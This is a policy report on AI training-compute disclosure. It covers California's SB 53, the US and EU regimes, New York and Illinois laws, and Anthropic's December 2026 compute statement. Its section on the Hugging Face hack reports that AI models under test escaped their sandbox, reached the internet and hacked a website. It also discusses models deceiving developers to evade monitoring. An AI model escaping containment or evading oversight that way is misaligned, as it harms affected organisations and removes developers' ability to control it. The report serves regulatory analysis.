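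The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this to reporters gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption, for cheaper models that anyone can download. By September, the large companies had read the text but most open-source developers had not seen it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Under the EU's rules, the public can read what developers must report but not the reports, whereas in the United States the public and many smaller developers cannot read the rules either.

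The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing two leading American models by September. That month, the administration agreed to produce documents about the framework after the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

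On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create board committees to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law. For now, American reporting duties tied to training compute come from the states.

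## What does California's SB 53 make public, and what has it missed?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It does not require them to report how much compute they used to the public or the state. They must publish mainly safety information, such as how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what their assessments found and how they guard the model against theft. When two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

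### Which companies the law covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, heavily for models that reason at length. Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

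A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. Only the compute that the company itself uses seems to count, so a firm that lightly modifies someone else's model is probably outside the law. The EU sets a fixed threshold for such modifications, a third of the original model's compute.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties, and all of the civil penalties, apply only to large developers. A young company with little revenue but ample investment could train a frontier model and have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Such a company could plausibly exist, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run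 at the threshold costs about $70 million.

These limits arose because legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030.

Excluding smaller models matters because California's threshold is ten times the EU's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of California's threshold in pre-training, and Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models fell below it. The Legislature wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

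### What companies must write, and for whom

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Kept current, with a yearly review | Public |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | By the release of a new model | Public |
| Transparency report: risk assessments | Large developers | By the release of a new model | Public |
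| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other authorities |

In its safety framework, a company explains how it handles ten subjects, including the point at which it would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does when a model reaches that point, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights. The company must also explain how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight.

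The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

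Each company decides when a model counts as dangerous and what precautions to take, because the act sets no minimum standard for either. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Legal enforcement makes these promises more credible, but it also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise little.

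A developer must publish the transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a model. A rival might learn something about a model's abilities from these summaries, but by then it can usually try the model itself.

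Companies may redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The Legislature considered competition as well as safety, declaring that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". It did not explain "competition", but presumably meant commercial competition, in which customers can compare how carefully companies test their products, rather than the competition between nations that BIS wanted to monitor.

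### The missing compute total

SB 53 does not require companies to disclose their total training compute. The figure is not among the ten subjects the framework must cover or the required contents of the transparency report, and it would appear in the internal risk summaries or incident form sent to the state only if a company volunteered it. Companies also do not have to tell California when they cross the compute threshold. Compute is the basis for deciding which companies the law covers, but outsiders learn mainly about capabilities and safety practices.

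SB 53 doesn't require companies to file their compute figures, so there is no filing to leak or steal. This is good protection against racing over those figures. Published system cards don't reveal them indirectly either. A card is weak evidence that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, because a company can publish the same kind of card for a smaller model.

California may struggle to tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is below the threshold. Outside estimates are often too rough to settle it. If Epoch AI used a model's test scores to estimate its training compute at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the method's average error would mean a true figure anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

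The Legislature anticipated this problem too. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. But the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation, but legislators removed that provision.

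Employees are another possible source. The act protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An engineer who runs the training cluster would know the compute total best, but may not qualify for this protection.

### What the state receives in confidence

The summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. They cover a company's own use of its models, which can include models it hasn't released. A rival could learn more from these summaries than from anything else SB 53 requires, because they may indicate what the company's best unreleased model can do. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

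An incident report is much shorter. The company gives the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

Incident reports, internal-risk summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may still send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, although they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. That permission does not mention the internal-risk summaries, the documents that would most interest a federal official worried about the race with China.

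From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Until the first report comes out, outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported.

The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Embarrassment probably deters the largest companies more than the fine does.

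### The Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

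*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The act's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or losing control of a model, counts only if it kills or injures someone, which breaking into a website normally does not do.

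A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The act's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks that AI systems carry out on their own, but the act sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The hack was this kind of attack, but on a much smaller scale.

The act's remaining category comes closest to what happened, and it doesn't depend on injuries. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except during a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's models did get around their controls, but lawyers could still argue about whether they used deception, what the test was designed to elicit and how much catastrophic risk the episode demonstrated. The company is the first to judge all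 of these points.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. If Euractiv's account of OpenAI's notification is right, OpenAI gave a foreign authority a legally required report about an event it had no duty to report to California.

The gap reopened an argument in California over SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Pho reports. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

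It isn't clear that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have prevented the hack. A developer can shut down an escaped model only after noticing the escape, and Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months beforehand. The bill would have helped more with the missing compute figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. The state might have been able to use a cloud company's records to check who had crossed the threshold.

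On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

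The definition doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so it would cover the Hugging Face hack. It might still miss an escape in which a model copies itself to a rented server without accessing anyone else's secrets, which the EU's AI Office would treat as a serious incident. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since it had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing its own incident and a legal duty would bind its competitors too. That doesn't make the proposal bad, because if every company must report its escapes, none gains an advantage by keeping quiet.

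The public has so far responded to the disclosures mostly with calls to slow AI development. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, says the disclosures led many Americans and some company leaders to call for the industry to pace its development and for stricter regulation. Newsom had reason to describe the response this way because he was justifying new rules, and the disclosures concerned safety failures, not the size of training runs. Still, they are an example of companies prompting calls for restraint by publishing damaging facts about their most advanced models.

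### Trust, and the missing means to verify

Newsom's order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on four possible changes: placing independent auditors inside the large developers' labs, having outsiders verify the documents that companies file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the recent losses of control.

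Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", private bodies with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a company that volunteers for an audit can cite it if someone later sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case. The agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying these organisations.

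Six days before the agency's deadline, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the fullest assessment so far of how to implement SB 53. It starts from the dilemma that regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims.

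Carnegie's assessment says several basic questions remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also asks the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and might advance very quickly. It still considers SB 53 a critical first step, and notes that New York and Illinois have already followed it.

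They are sympathetic judges of the act. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and one of their advisers OpenAI. The act's text supports a harsher view of the "verify" half than theirs. It gives the state documents to read, bans materially misleading statements, protects whistleblowers and lets the state sue. It does not give officials a right to test a model or require an independent check of a company's account. A company could describe its risks too optimistically in good faith without breaking any rule.

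### The November recommendations

The agency's report came out on 18 November. Its main proposals, which appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would turn a disclosure law into something closer to a licensing regime:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent bodies would test models and verify compliance during training, development and deployment.
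- Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The recommendations would also change who counts as a large developer. A company that invests heavily in AI research and development would qualify whatever its revenue, according to comments by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing, in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). This would bring in well-funded start-ups with few customers. It would also move the law further from using compute alone to decide which developers it covers, though a company's research spending can be as sensitive as its compute total.

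AVERI also agreed with the report that independent verifiers should first monitor companies' steps towards recursive self-improvement. This would require them to learn how far a company has automated its research. A competitor would find this information much more useful than a published safety framework, so it matters a great deal whether the verifiers keep it confidential.

The governor's collection of comments consists of praise, so it doesn't show how much opposition the plan will meet. In one of the comments, Charlie Bullock, who analysed BIS's reporting proposal in 2024, called the report excellent but observed that it leaves open who would select the verifiers and who would pay them. If developers do both, verifiers will have a reason to go easy on them.

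Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature from January on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers, none of which is law yet. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Moses explains that a bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of legislators approve an urgency clause. He expects federal resistance to binding standards because the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

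### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ more in what happens after a company writes its documents.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks, as in California. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. Registration gives the state something California lacks, a list of companies that accept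 that the law covers them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on verification. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before those that California's legislators cut from SB 53 would have started. An auditor can check a company's published account against its records without making those records public. The audits may also matter in California and New York, because the largest developers operate in all three states and any false statement an auditor finds in a safety framework would be relevant there too.

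## What can a regulator and a rival each learn from the figures?

Suppose an auditor confirms that a company used exactly 10^26 FLOP to train a model. A regulator learns from the figure that a large training run took place and roughly what it cost, but little about what the model can do. A rival can compare the figure with the model's public test scores to see how much ability the company gets from its computing power, which is hard to find out any other way. The rival can't reconstruct the model from the figure.

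### Cost, but not capability

The compute total gives only a rough idea of what a run cost. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP assumes that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $125 million at the same price. They also cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run of this size costs less each year. A regulator also can't tell from the total whether the company used 100,000 chips for a month or 25,000 for four months.

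Compute is a guide to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but it is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities and an even rougher one to the harm it might do. Heim and Koessler note that harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can cope with an attack.

### Why equal totals produce unequal models

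Developers keep improving their algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability they get from a given amount of compute. The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares Alibaba's Qwen2 72B with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. The two took roughly the same compute to train, but Qwen2 can complete much longer tasks. A high compute total can also be a sign of inefficiency. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* says the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for poor efficiency. If that is right, the first model to cross the American threshold did so partly because its developer's training methods lagged behind its rivals'.

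Reinforcement learning has loosened the link further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures the raw model that comes out of pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write code. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article compares the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published with scores on a capability index that combines many tests. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models:

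| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored well below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

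According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its models' gains came from further training. A regulator who looked only at pre-training compute would have seen no change over that period.

Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning in the total, but this helps less than one might expect because the total combines it with pre-training, which has very different effects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers a model learning to do very long tasks that it can only pass or fail. The model may have to write a million tokens to gain less than one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, whereas in pre-training it can learn something from every token. The article puts the information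 gained per operation at around a millionth of what pre-training yields. Those few bits can still matter a great deal, because they concern whether the model completes the job. A legal total of 10^26 FLOP could therefore describe a model with almost any mixture of the two kinds of training.

Developers and users can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute at inference, when the model produces each answer. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to regulate inference, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses extra inference compute in these ways. It finds that no law with a training threshold imposes any duty on inference.

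*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a simple way to combine the two, which it admits is imperfect:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b express how much each kind of compute matters. If they were equal, ten times more computing per answer would make up for ten times less training. But a regulator could not calculate the second term when training ends, because customers decide later how much computing to use for each answer.

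This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from inference level off, and that a model of GPT-4's ability might not make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Raising that plateau takes skilled researchers a long time. The paper still considers inference a big challenge to thresholds, because a rule that counted it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

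Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, also makes reported compute a less reliable guide to capability. Under the EU's guidelines, the small model's total can leave out the compute used to train the larger one, so a regulator may see a low figure for a very capable model. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to stay under a threshold, including reusing components of existing models and expanding a small model into a larger one.

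### The dispute over compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker distrusts the whole approach because of these problems. In a 2024 paper that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they want only as a first filter. They also treat finding a better algorithm as progress rather than evasion. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

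Heim and Koessler's defence of the threshold as a filter works better for the harmless models it catches than for the dangerous models it misses. Later tests will clear the harmless ones, but nobody is obliged to test the dangerous ones at all. Algorithmic efficiency, reinforcement learning, inference and distillation all make such misses more likely, since each lets a capable model stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth five to 20 times as much training compute. A model with a total of 10^25 FLOP might then perform like an unimproved model with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

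By 2025, Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, had already moved some way towards Hooker's position. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They advise against using a compute threshold to track a particular level of ability over the years, and would instead use it to identify the ten to 20 most advanced models at any time. This more modest aim still depends on the most advanced models being among those with the highest compute totals, which may not hold, because an efficient developer's best model could use less compute than an inefficient developer's second-best.

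Critics of compute have found it hard to agree on a replacement that is available as early. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pre-training loss to set limits on their own progress. According to 机器之心, he chose loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary tests do, and is known before the riskier reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. He adds that, because customers don't pay for loss, a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it ends pre-training. Compute is harder to manipulate because a cloud company's records can expose a false total.

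### Working backwards from the total

A rival is less interested in whether a model is dangerous than in how to build one as good. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives it a place to start, but one equation can't determine two unknowns, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The rival has to assume a ratio between them. A common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter. Writing r for the ratio, D = r × N, and so

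N ≈ √(C ÷ 6r)

If a developer used 10^26 operations (C) and 20 tokens per parameter (r), the model would have about 910 billion parameters (N), the square root of 10^26 ÷ 120. The developer would have trained it on about 18 trillion tokens.

Few companies now follow that rule, because it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many customers may prefer to train a smaller one on more text. Llama 3.1 405B's total implies about 39 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published figures work out at 673 tokens for each active parameter. The same 10^26 FLOP could therefore describe any of these models:

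| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 60 | 530 billion | 32 trillion |
| 120 | 370 billion | 45 trillion |
| 673, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 160 billion | 106 trillion |

The uncertainty grows when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, because the formula then gives only the number of active parameters. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1 as having 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about one parameter in 33. A model with 910 billion active parameters and DeepSeek's proportions would have nearly 30 trillion parameters in all. At the other extreme, a model with 160 billion parameters that used all of them on every token would have the same total training compute.

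The share of compute used for reinforcement learning is also unknown. If the developer used half of the 10^26 operations for it, only 5 × 10^25 went into pre-training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would mean a model with 650 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens.

The precision of the total hardly matters to a rival. The estimated number of parameters grows with the square root of the total, so a total that is 30% too high makes the estimate only 14% too high. A second fact about the model would help the rival far more. Companies that build on a model in the EU already receive its number of parameters. If the compute total were also public, a rival that was also a customer could estimate the amount of training data with a single division. The rival still wouldn't know which texts the developer had chosen, how the developer had cleaned them or what tasks it had used for reinforcement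 learning. Those choices explain much of the difference in quality between models trained with the same compute budget.

### What rivals can already see

AI companies used to publish more details about their models and training. OpenAI changed that practice in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training compute from its technical report, citing both competition and safety. A common outside estimate of the training compute is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI has never had to confirm it.

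The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have compiled since 2023, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and customers. It gives separate points for disclosing the compute used in the final training run and in all the research behind it. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed how many operations they had used for the first time, after the researchers had asked them for standard reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had since fallen from 58 to about 41, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about it.

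Part of the fall comes from the test itself, because the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several stricter. But companies' behaviour changed too. The researchers again asked for reports, and only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Stanford HAI adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

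In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed total training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it stopped giving a figure, although it was still one of the three most open companies in the index. The 2024 total is far below every threshold at which general-purpose models take on extra safety duties, so voluntary disclosure had been producing compute totals mainly for the models regulators least needed them for. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure of this kind of information.

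Without official totals, rivals can consult Epoch AI's rough estimates. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute*, a chart built on Epoch AI's data, that figures for recent and undisclosed models may change. Anyone budgeting from such an estimate could easily plan for twice or half the right amount.

Rivals have much better information about what the models can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anyone who pays for access can also run their own tests, and system cards describe the dangerous abilities that a developer has looked for. At least for released models, a company doesn't need a compute total to tell whether it is ahead or behind.

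A mandatory public figure would let rivals connect a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Suppose two models score equally well, and the filings show that one took 10^25 FLOP and the other 10^26. The second company now knows that a method ten times as efficient exists, and that it would do better to look for that method than to buy more chips. If both filings had shown 10^26, it would have learned that there was no such gap to close. Disclosure therefore does the most harm to the most efficient company, because it reveals that a better method exists, though not what the method is. An inefficient company's figure would embarrass it more than it would help its rivals.

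Mandatory reporting also matters because companies that report voluntarily can choose when to do so and for which model. They have most reason to disclose a figure when it makes them look good.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

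IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, alongside the figure, McCandlish's argument that compute is a poorer guide to how fast frontier AI is advancing than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much. He concluded that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run.

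He also argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He blamed it for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, although California's narrow definition of a reportable incident was also an obstacle. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thought the change was reasonable, though he said it might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He couldn't see their figures, but he believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently, so a lower threshold would cover more Claude models that now fall below 10^26.

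McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons and that publishing this one had a downside, but he judged the issue important enough to justify it. The downside is real, by the reasoning above, because Anthropic told its competitors that its results had come more from method than from scale. But the claim is also good publicity for a company that wants investors and customers to believe it gets more from each chip. Anthropic also gives up less than it appears to by supporting a lower threshold, since the EU already applies its strictest duties to models above 10^25.

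Anthropic had disclosed a similar fact before. In 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Mollick also wrote, in a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that future models would be much bigger. Either most of those models did not grow as much as expected, or they started from a much lower total than outsiders assumed.

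McCandlish's statement did not name the models below the threshold or give a total for any of them. "Most" allows for some models above 10^26, perhaps including the most capable, and "considerably less" could mean half or a twentieth. He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong. That doesn't settle whether they include compute used to generate training data, or whether some of the smaller models learned from larger ones.

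Even so, outsiders began revising their estimates within hours. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, explained that he had previously put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

His new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

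6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

To make the new estimate fit Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to change his assumptions about how efficiently its chips run and what number format it trains in. His one new fact was an upper limit, and he could adjust at least four quantities to match it. A competitor with its own large models and former Anthropic employees on its staff could probably narrow the possibilities further, but it would be using the same method.

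Nesov thought the statement consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), another outside guess, estimated in April that Mythos had between ten and 20 trillion parameters. If it had ten trillion and used them all on every token, 10^26 FLOP would have covered fewer than two trillion tokens, which is implausibly few. If it used only one parameter in 30, the same compute would have covered 50 trillion tokens, which is quite plausible. A reader can't tell from McCandlish's statement whether the guess about Mythos was wrong or Mythos was an exception.

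Kaplan's article, published the same day, probably helped competitors more. It gave the losses of Anthropic's models back to 2023 and revealed three unreleased models. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Competitors could therefore see how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its products, and no compute law requires a company to publish that gap. Comparisons between companies are less exact because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, and the two companies' losses are on different scales.

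Foreign governments could read all of this as easily as American competitors could. 机器之心 and IT之家 both published detailed accounts in Chinese on 5 December. A state short of advanced chips might be encouraged, because the final training run behind a leading model appears to need less hardware than the state had assumed. One commenter on LessWrong drew the related conclusion that secret training projects would be easier than the designers of an international pause had assumed.

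That inference goes too far if it treats the final run as all the compute a rival needs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. The totals counted under the law leave out much of that compute. A rival that planned only for the published figure would omit the many earlier attempts that taught Anthropic how to do the final run. Nesov made a different objection. He guessed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's newer methods were about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take around 10^26 FLOP.

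Regulators learned different things depending on what they already had. The EU's AI Office is entitled to the total for any new model above 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic sells in Europe, so it should have learned nothing about those models from the upper limit posted on X. California, which has no right to ask for the figure, learned from the post that most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under its own law. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The timing was useful because the first annual review of the law's definitions was about to begin.

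The statement also casts doubt on forecasts that regulators might use to set a threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 81 by the end of 2028. If other leading developers are becoming as efficient as Anthropic, a fixed threshold could catch large, mediocre models while missing some of the best. In 2025, the obvious worry was instead that it would catch too many models.

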